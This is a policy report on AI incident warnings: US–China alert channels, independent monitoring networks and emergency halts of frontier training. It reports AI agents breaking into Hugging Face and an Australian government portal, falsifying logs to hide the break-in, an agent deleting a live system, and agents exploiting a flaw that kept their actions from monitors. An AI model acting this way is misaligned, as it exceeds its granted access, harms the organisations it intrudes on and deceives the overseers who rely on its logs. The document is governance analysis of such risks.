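In July, nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters account cited by VOA, the American state broadcaster. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began.

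The victim raised the alarm, and the company running the agents recognised its own part in the attack four days after the news was public. This is a problem for all three laws, because their deadlines start when the developer finds out. Counting from 20 July, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, the European code's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August, 24 days after the attack started. It is also far from certain that SB 53 covered the case. Nobody was hurt, so coverage would depend on whether the falsified logs counted as deceiving OpenAI, and on whether a hacking exercise is a test "designed to elicit" deception.

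The warning in the Australian case took longer. On 18 June, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company learned of the access in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

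Between 44 and 74 of those days passed before OpenAI learned of the incident, at some point in August, and another 10 to 40 passed before the Australian government did. Better reporting rules could have shortened only the second period. None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, since they direct reports to Brussels, Sacramento or Albany. Data-breach laws generally put the duty to report on whoever holds the data, who cannot report a break-in they have not noticed.

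Two cases are a tiny sample, and neither involved a rival state. Lawyers, diplomats and intelligence agencies would all want to review a warning to a rival state before it was sent.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have tried to talk about AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year in Lima, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons (Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

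US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told reporters on 20 September, after talks in New York with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) quotes him as wanting more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

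Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in late September 2026 to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House published its text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. The two are nearly identical, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Each sets up a dialogue on risks and benefits and covers the incident channel in one sentence. The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

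In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing advanced models before release. He described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). As EconoTimes points out, China's public summary did not list the testing exchange or Bessent's other work areas, so these were American expectations rather than items both sides had agreed on.

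Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told journalists in the city that at least minimal safety measures would be a good thing. When asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

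Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement is a statement of intent by one of the two presidents and does not amount to an agreement.

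The understanding that humans should take part in military decisions is not much firmer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it rests on what Bessent told a television interviewer and does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

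By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the alert channel was open. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in the middle of the month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the governments have not settled

The most basic open question is what would set off an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects alerts to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The June intrusion into the Medicare portal would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's if the portal had been in China. Neither threshold would cover a model that showed a dangerous ability while still inside its developer's laboratory, when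 a halt would have the most time to work.

Nobody has said who would answer the line. Triolo thinks it needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutes. But the National Security Council and diplomats handled the Geneva talks, and the new channel's main American spokesman is the Treasury secretary. An official who receives a message at night about an agent with stolen credentials has to know whom to alert. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argues that an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

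Governments also have no warnings to send through the channel unless companies report to them first. Triolo considers domestic reporting systems a precondition on both sides. In the United States, the closest federal equivalent is a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that by the end of the year they would have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety, and would announce a process for ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include a duty to tell the government when a model accesses systems in this way.

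Finally, no published text specifies what happens after an alert. The receiving government has no stated right to ask questions, and the sender has no duty to stop the system. According to EconoTimes, the writer Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

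Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, the channel will stay limited for some time. He still sees some value in the dialogue for building confidence.

Two proposals would have the United States and China communicate regularly about AI incidents. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel, limited to technical information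 and used regularly between emergencies. It would cover shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties, and leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels.

Regular use is good advice, but the maritime precedent is less reassuring than its advocates suggest. China cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. A forum that either side can suspend to express displeasure may be closed during the crisis it exists for. Excluding hostile acts is also hard, because nobody knows in the first hours of an intrusion whether it is an accident. In July, OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents. The channel would have to accept messages about incidents of unknown origin, including ones that later turn out to be attacks.

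### Three precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Washington–Moscow hotline in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, one of Khrushchev's letters had taken nearly 12 hours to arrive and be decoded. The hotline was a teletype link, because written messages are less likely to be misunderstood or mistranslated than speech, and operators at both ends exchanged test messages around the clock. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards the ship were only going to investigate.

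The hotline did not require either country to tell the other anything. A separate agreement in 1971 obliges each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty covers a narrow set of incidents, and each side badly wants the other to know that such an explosion was an accident.

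States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, following the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April. The Soviet Union had announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, nearly three days later, and only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The convention requires a country to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the states at risk "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. Notification of accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to notify.

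In the autumn of 2017, a cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted over Europe, and no state notified the others of a release. Scientists used monitoring data to trace it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The levels were low, so whether the convention applied is debatable. The episode still shows that a state can stay silent even when dozens of others are measuring the radiation.

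The International Health Regulations of 2005 set out the most detailed procedure. Officials assess whether an outbreak meets four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it is likely to spread abroad, and it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If it meets at least two, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. States must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. The WHO may also ask a state to confirm reports from other sources, and the state then has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the state refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

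Covid-19 tested most of this. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a notice about a pneumonia outbreak on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and its systems picked up a separate report from an online disease-monitoring service. By the WHO's own timeline, it asked for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, a day or so beyond the limit. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but no genome was public until a group of scientists released one on 11 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, in its 2021 review, thought the WHO could have done so on 22 January. The panel also criticized the many governments that had received the warning but waited through February to see how things developed.

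| | What triggers a notice | Deadline | Can others raise the alarm? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | nothing; leaders decide | none | no | used successfully in 1967 |
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | release that may cross a border and affect safety | "forthwith" | not under the convention | no notice of the 2017 release |
| Health regulations, 2005 | two yeses out of four questions | 24 hours after assessment | yes, through the WHO | late information on Covid-19, slow response |
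| US–China AI channel, 2026 | undefined | undefined | no known provision | none yet |

The AI channel currently most resembles the hotline. It would suit a crisis in which both governments already know that something has happened and each wants to know what the other intends. For a halt, it is more useful for one government to warn the other that one of its own models has become dangerous, before the other has noticed anything. The hotline gave neither country a reason to send such a warning.

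### Why a government may stay silent

The first reason is blame, since a government that reports an accident admits that its company caused it or its regulators missed it, and may face claims for damages. The second is secrecy. A useful alert explains what the model did and how anyone found out, which may expose a weakness in the victim's systems or a method of surveillance. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect such information.

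Sharing a warning about AI can also put the sender at a competitive disadvantage. From an alert about a model's new capability, a rival learns that the capability is possible, and perhaps roughly how to achieve it. The rival may also use the alert to justify new restrictions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Afterwards, Bessent defended the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne). A Chinese official deciding whether to report an accident could reasonably expect the US to cite it in the next round of export controls.

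In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within about two days other countries began banning flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations require governments to justify such measures to the WHO, but the requirement did not protect South Africa, whose government complained that it was being punished for its openness.

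Suppose a government would lose 10 units of money, prestige and advantage by admitting an accident, and 30 if it hid the accident and others found out. If the chance of discovery is q, hiding the accident loses 30q on average, so the government does better by admitting it only when q is above one third. Rules can change the decision by reducing the loss from admission, raising the penalty for concealment or making discovery more likely.

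When an agent breaks into a foreign network, the chance of discovery is often high, and a government that stays silent also risks the victim mistaking the intrusion for an attack and retaliating. Both governments therefore have good reason to report such cases promptly. If the dangerous behaviour never leaves the laboratory, the chance of discovery may be close to zero unless somebody inside talks. A voluntary channel is likely to carry many alerts about intrusions and almost none about behaviour inside laboratories, unless sources independent of the developers make concealment riskier.

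The simplest reform is to make admitting a problem less risky. American aviation has long done this. Pilots who report a mistake within ten days to a programme run by NASA, rather than by the regulator, usually escape a penalty if the mistake was unintentional and not a crime. The two governments could similarly agree that an alert is not an admission of liability and that neither will use one to justify sanctions. The second promise would be difficult to enforce, because a government that wants to restrict chip sales can always find another reason. A safe harbour for companies is easier to enforce, but it has to exclude recklessness or it would reward the developers who take the least care.

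Fixed triggers would also give officials less room to wait for a better moment to send a notice, and sending one would reveal little about how alarmed they were. For example, each side could be required to report any case in which one of its models enters a computer system in the other's territory without permission. The health regulations' right to ask a question and receive an answer within a day would be worth copying too. A government that had seen something odd in its networks could then ask the other side about it without making an accusation.

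Confidentiality makes all of these rules easier to accept, but it leaves everyone else without the warnings. If Washington and Beijing share their alerts only with each other, a country in Australia's position in June would learn nothing from the channel, even if the agent had entered one of its own systems.

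## Parallel information networks

The planned alert channel between Washington and Beijing can carry only what a developer has noticed and reported, and it works only while both governments trust it. A parallel information network is a source or route of warning that does not depend on developers' reports, official channels or the public internet. The phrase has no settled use in AI governance, and researchers have mostly proposed its components separately. Some would search public data for warning signs, while others would place evaluators inside companies or build emergency links between governments.

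### Where the ordinary route breaks

Developers can report only the incidents they detect. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, Anthropic learned of its models' breaches only when it reviewed old test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and Meta made a similar discovery.

A company can also disband the team that checks its models for danger. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report from August that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models had crossed danger thresholds. OpenAI may have given the work to other staff, but any government that relied on the team had no say in the change. Mengesha writes that companies resist precise triggers because vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha also warns that without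 steady funding, live monitoring decays into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

Communications can fail even when someone has noticed the danger. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on lectures that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave in Toronto in November. Christiano described an AI system that recruits human allies and sets people against one another while a government tries to shut it down. Ordinary people would not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble. Officials who knew that forged warnings were circulating would have to doubt the real ones too. No AI system has done this to a government, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did falsify logs.

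### What a second source adds

Suppose developers' reports miss 20% of dangers, and a second source also misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the two sources together miss only 4% of dangers (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that half of each source's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in company data that both rely on. That gap hides 10% of dangers from both. Of the remaining 90%, each source misses one ninth for reasons of its own, and by chance both miss the same danger in 0.9 × 1/9 × 1/9, or 1.1%, of all cases. In total they miss about 11%. With m as each source's miss rate and s as the chance that the shared cause blinds both, the formula is

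missed by both = s + (m − s)² / (1 − s)

| Share of each source's misses with a common cause | Dangers that two sources both miss | Dangers that three sources all miss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4% | 0.8% |
| a quarter | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| half | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| three quarters | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| all | 20% | 20% |

If half the misses have a common cause, adding a third source with the same weakness raises the detection rate by only one percentage point. Choosing a second source whose misses are unrelated to those of the first raises it by seven instead. These figures rest on invented miss rates because nobody has measured the real ones, but the comparison is a good reason to check what a new source has in common with the old ones before paying for it. Two sources may depend on the same company data or use the same AI tools to sort it. They may also share an idea of what danger looks like and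 overlook anything that doesn't fit.

A second source also adds false alarms. If each source wrongly flags 5% of safe training runs, and their errors are unrelated, a government that reacts to either one will react to almost 10% of safe runs. This strengthens the case for a first response that takes little effort, such as asking the developer a question.

### Monitoring from public data

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed plan for an independent source in *Signals in the Noise*, which appeared three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They borrow from open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information) and from the methods security firms use to track hackers. They interviewed 14 specialists, including AI security engineers and people who investigate nuclear proliferation or war crimes from public sources.

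Their work covers two kinds of danger. In one, an agent escapes and gathers resources for itself. In the other, an agent that an institution deliberately installed goes beyond its task. Their example of the second is a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the quickest solution, which caused a 13-hour outage.

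Bollinger and colleagues list 12 signs of such behaviour and rate how feasible each is to observe and how much it would reveal.

| Signs | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' published transcripts of manipulative or disobedient AI; output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | high | high |
| Traffic to the companies that run frontier models; plausible explanations that conceal what a system is doing | medium | high |
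| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | low, but high with regulatory access | high |
| Procurement and budget records; public code and leaked access keys; AI incident databases | high | medium |
| Suppliers' security records; telltale habits in how agents set up servers; unusual chains of decisions | medium | medium |
| Activity that never pauses, or is too fast for a person | medium | low |

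They also sort the traces an agent leaves into three tiers of access. Anyone can collect the first tier, which includes incident databases and public code. Collecting the second requires access to a platform or network. The third includes the agent's internal logs, which outsiders can reach only with the owner's consent, through legal process or by getting access to the machine itself. These logs generally contain the most information about what an agent did and why.

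Published transcripts are the most developed source. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank that runs the Loss of Control Observatory, collected more than 183,000 of them. It identified 698 credible incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one per 262 transcripts. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the period, though growing use of agents could account for part of that. The main drawback for halting development is that transcripts come from customers. A model still in training has no customers, so transcripts provide no warning at the stage when stopping would be easiest.

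Bollinger and colleagues have more confidence in monitoring network traffic. An agent that relies on a hosted frontier model has to send the provider a request for every step of its reasoning, and few providers host such models. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

That judgement looks too optimistic. Ordinary software developers generate the same kind of traffic, and the paper acknowledges that volume alone is not a reliable sign. A very active agent might write 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day at a cost of about $75, which would hardly stand out on a large customer's bill. The same interviewee put the minimum hardware for a frontier-capable system at 8 to 16 GPUs, which fit in one or two servers, so a group with its own copy of the weights could avoid the providers. In July, the agents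 belonged to the company that ran the model, and the episode began as an internal test, so their requests would presumably have looked like part of one.

The paper's main claim is that none of its three priorities for monitoring needs the cooperation of AI companies or intelligence agencies. But its own table rates the feasibility of one of them, the search for unexpected connections and copies, as low without regulatory access.

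Public data sometimes exposes a secret, but a warning system cannot depend on companies leaking documents by mistake. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left documents about Claude Mythos Preview in an unsecured data store, and outsiders learned of the model, its abilities and the company's own assessment of its risks weeks before the announcement.

False reports are another problem. Many accounts on Moltbook, a social network supposedly populated by AI agents, turned out to be run or directed by people. Companies may exaggerate what their models can do to impress investors, and a rival state could plant alarming transcripts to get a competitor's work stopped. Bollinger and colleagues therefore want analysts to treat an unverified report as a lead and corroborate it with technical evidence from outside the company. This is hard to automate. A security engineer told the researchers that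 years of attempts to flag abnormal computer activity automatically had "never really succeeded".

### A proposed monitoring body

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body to collect these signs continuously. It would be federated, so that governments, universities, charities and individual analysts could contribute findings under common standards. The body would work similarly to the open-source information system that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs alongside its nuclear inspections. National AI safety institutes, some of which already test models before release, would help it get data that companies do not publish.

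The budget would be about $50 million over the first two to three years, mainly from philanthropists. A cap would limit the share from any one donor or region, and company money routed through a foundation would still count as company money. The cap may matter more than the size of the budget, because most philanthropy for AI safety comes from the United States and Britain. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust a warning about a Chinese laboratory from a body that American foundations paid for.

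The monitoring body would need to use AI, because there is too much public data for people to read. Software would screen the data first, and analysts would judge whatever it flagged. Bollinger and colleagues reasonably distinguish this from letting AI govern AI, since people would still make the decisions. Relying on AI can still make the body less useful as a second source. If a developer and the body screen their data with the same model, both may miss a pattern that the model overlooks.

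Using models from several companies would reduce this risk, and analysts could read a random sample of what the software rejected. If one rejected item in 1,000 were important, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

If the body succeeded, it would become a target for spies, because its files would describe weaknesses in AI companies and their models. An AI system trying to avoid shutdown might also try to obtain those files. Federation could spread the records so that one break-in would not expose them all, but it would also give attackers more places to break into. Publishing the methods helps people evade them as well as contribute to them. The proposed compromise is to publish the general approach and share detailed signatures only within a restricted group.

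The body would have no power to demand logs or stop a training run. Its designers intend this because they think an institution responsible for both monitoring and emergency response would do both badly. But a government could receive a correct warning and do nothing. Mengesha objects to proposals of this kind on the grounds that monitoring is necessary but does not coordinate a response. At a minimum, governments would have to agree in advance who receives the body's warnings and how soon that person must answer.

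Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, would start by requiring more disclosure. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, which draws on a New York Times article, describes his idea of an international monitoring system like air traffic control. The law would require AI researchers to post information about their training runs in a public database, where academics, auditors and rival companies could watch it in real time. With many more people looking, one of them might recognise a danger that the developer had missed. But developers would still write the entries, so the database would not provide an independent source of information. It would also show competitors what each company was doing, which is one reason governments might refuse it.

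### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators working inside a company could see what public data does not show. Amodei included them in his September plan for slowing the industry, and Choe reports in *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM* that Anthropic was already carrying out one part of the plan alone. OpenAI has also agreed to let independent experts evaluate its models, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026). The article covers a paper that proposes that governments require such auditors. The paper's more than 20 contributors include Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

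METR's investigation of Anthropic relied on access that the company could have refused. A company can break a promise of access more easily than a legal duty to provide it, and would be most tempted to do so when the findings were bad.

The American nuclear regulator has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. They can walk around the site without an escort, and they have to move on after some years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor. Resident inspectors had been on site for years without recognising the problem, because they shared the operator's belief that the acid deposits were harmless.

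In AI, parallel information channels would most likely fail together because they rely on the same record of what a model did. An evaluator who reads the company's summaries will miss what they omit, and raw logs are no better if agents can alter them. Evaluators would need records that the agents cannot write to. They would also need permission to warn a government directly, without the company approving the text. If secrecy rules prevented such a warning, the government would still depend on the company for information.

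### Whistleblowers

Employees know things that outsiders might not think to ask about. In June 2024, Digital Trends reported, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter saying that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". By 2026 such warnings had become much more common. In late July more than 1,000 employees across the major companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew more than 170 million views within a week, The Straits Times reports. Joe Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic, resigned days later. He wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because, if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their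 place.

These warnings about the direction of the whole industry drew enormous attention, but they did not identify a specific training run for a government to stop. A warning that could start a halt would be more like a copy of a test result, or a statement from an engineer who had watched a model leave its test environment. Such evidence usually belongs to the employer, so disclosing it is legally much riskier than publishing an opinion. California's strongest protections may not cover the engineer who finds it.

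A report from inside a company may also be mistaken, malicious or forged. AI makes it easy to fabricate a convincing test log, and a competitor would gain from getting a rival's training suspended. An embedded evaluator could check many such reports within a day, because the whistleblower can say where to look and the evaluator has the right to look there. The company need not learn who made the report. This check would be less useful if the evaluator could see only what the company had selected.

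Fear of leaks may also lead a company to restrict who sees dangerous test results, which leaves fewer people able to report later ones.

### Scientists in rival states

Scientists on both sides of the Cold War kept talking when their governments would not. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought them together and helped prepare the ground for the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. In 1986, while the Soviet Union had paused its nuclear testing, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place American seismometers near the main Soviet test site. When Moscow resumed testing in 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The scientists had built an independent source of data, but the host government could still shut it off.

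AI researchers have begun similar meetings. In March 2024 Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. People who have worked together on a definition can later judge quickly whether a reported incident is serious. A Chinese researcher may also believe a strange claim about an American laboratory more readily from a colleague of ten years than from an official whose government has just tightened export controls.

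These contacts would work poorly as an alarm. A scientist who privately told a foreign colleague about a dangerous model could be prosecuted for revealing secrets, and in both countries most people who know about unreleased models work for companies. Scientists can more safely explain a warning that has already arrived through another route, so that their own government takes it seriously.

### Separate links for a crisis

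A warning from any of these sources still has to reach someone who can act. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a government-led project to build AI with general human-level abilities, proposes a warning channel modelled on the American CRITIC system. Established in 1959, CRITIC carries urgent national security messages over a secure government network, with automatic priority over other traffic. Its original aim was to reach the president within ten minutes. The adapted version would let contractors as well as officials report dangerous AI capabilities, and their reports would bypass several layers of managers who might delay them. But if hundreds of engineers could message the president directly, someone would soon have to filter the reports again, perhaps a duty officer with technical training.

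For governments, the equivalent is a link that still works when the internet is down or nobody trusts it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Their organisation, IST, describes its CATALINK project as building "a resilient global communications system" to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. IST designed it for nuclear crises. Leaders would send short written messages from simple, secure devices, and the network would carry them over whatever radio or satellite links still worked. Many countries could join, unlike a hotline between two capitals.

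Such a link does not need to be fast. A 200-word warning is about 1,200 characters, or 9,600 bits, and a radio link carrying 300 bits a second would send it in 32 seconds. Proving who sent the warning is more important than speed. The sender's device can combine the message with a secret key to produce a digital signature, and the receiver's device checks the signature with a matching public key that officials exchanged in person beforehand. The check fails if anyone alters the message on the way.

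How much this would help depends on why communication failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* (2025) lists four causes: a government refuses to engage, it uses the channel to coerce the other side, an outsider fakes messages, or someone sabotages the network. CATALINK's design addresses the last two. It can do little about a leader who will not answer. In 2022, for example, China cancelled its maritime talks with the United States even though the telephone lines still worked. A valid signature also proves only which device sent a message. If an AI system has deceived the official holding the device, the official can unknowingly send a false warning that passes every check.

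IST says it is still building CATALINK, so governments cannot yet count on it in an emergency. Tests would have to cover the officials who relay warnings as well as the radios. If two links end in the same ministry, the same official decides whether to wake the president, and both links fail if that official hesitates. Drills at unannounced hours, with some fake messages among the real ones, would measure how often officials hesitate and how long a warning takes to reach someone with the authority to order a halt.

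## Carrying out an emergency halt in companies and data centres

Once a warning has reached someone with the authority to act on it, physically carrying out a halt mostly means typing commands. According to Barnett and colleagues, shutting down a dangerous AI system is fairly straightforward if it runs only in data centres. It is harder to determine who may give the order, what else will stop working, and who decides that it is safe to restart.

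Four parties could stop a frontier model. Engineers on duty can end a single job, and executives can suspend a whole programme. The owner of the data centre, often a separate company, can disconnect the machines. A government can order any of the others to act if the law gives it that power. Engineers can act within minutes if company rules let them stop a job without asking permission. A government is slower but can reach every company on its territory.

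### From the order to the restart

An emergency stop inside a company has six stages.

1. Stop the training job. An engineer tells the program that assigns work to the chips to end the run. Developers save a checkpoint, a copy of the half-trained model, at regular intervals, so the company loses only the work since the last one.
2. Suspend tool access and deployment. Staff revoke the passwords and keys that let the model's agents into other systems. If the order covers public use, they also switch off the service to customers.
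3. Secure the weights. Staff lock the stored copies, block large transfers out of the building and preserve the logs for investigators.
4. Cut the network or the power, if the earlier commands fail or nobody trusts the result.
5. Confirm the stop, preferably with instruments that the AI system cannot reach, such as a separate power meter.
6. Set the conditions for restarting, and decide who judges whether the company has met them.

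The best order for the shutdown steps depends on the danger. In reinforcement learning (RL), a form of post-training in which a model learns from its attempts at tasks, agents may use a browser or a command line during training. If an agent is already attacking something, operators should cut off its tool access first. Cutting the power is a crude last step. It stops every running copy at once, but it also erases the chips' working memory, which may hold evidence, and leaves the stored weights intact.

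OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how quickly the company wants its staff to respond to warning signs during training. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its automated monitors detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

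An hour could pass between the first warning sign and the halt, long enough for an agent to copy a terabyte of weights four times over a ten-gigabit connection. Automatically cutting off an agent's access to its tools at the first sign and investigating afterwards would be safer, but it would interrupt many harmless runs.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, finds that legal provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect the last stage, the restart. Aviation has a better model. The American regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, after two crashes. Before lifting the ban, it required changes to the software and to pilot training, and its own pilots flew the modified aircraft.

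### Which tools already exist

Barnett and colleagues list 35 technical measures for halting or restricting AI and rate how ready each was in July 2025. Fifteen faced no technical obstacle, 12 needed significant work and 8 lacked a working prototype. This table shows the measures that matter most inside a company or data centre.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict work at the data centre, for example with chip kill switches or limits on connections | high | OpenAI has suspended work in its own research clusters |
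| Give only selected users access to a dangerous model | high | Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos 5 |
| Define dangerous levels of capability | medium | each company sets its own |
| Protect weights from theft | medium | each company largely decides how |
| Place auditors inside the company | medium | Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to it voluntarily |
| Use AI systems as auditors | low | OpenAI monitors its models in training this way |
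| Build usage limits into the chips | low | researchers have published designs |

A measure with a high grade requires no new inventions, but governments may still be far from ready to use it. Automated auditing seems to have advanced the most. OpenAI now requires it for all RL training and evaluation that gives tools to its stronger models, and estimates that the auditing adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors.

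Monitoring still has gaps. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards.

Using AI models as monitors also complicates a halt. An order to stop all inference would shut down the monitors too, just when the company needs to know whether anything is still running. The order would have to exempt them, or the company would need simpler monitoring that works without AI.

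### The pauses of 2026

The year's pauses are the best evidence of what companies can stop and how long they are willing to stop it.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | the attack on Hugging Face | frontier models running in research clusters with tools that could execute code or reach the internet | varied; some work was still paused on 18 August |
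| OpenAI, announced 18 August | the same attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level | RL training of the latest models intended for release | two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | the same | the largest planned RL run | until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | a research model reached the internet through a configuration error | training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days |
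| Anthropic, summer | followed its models' break-ins at three organisations | outside cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments | several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | safety concerns | the start of pretraining for its next model | at least six weeks |

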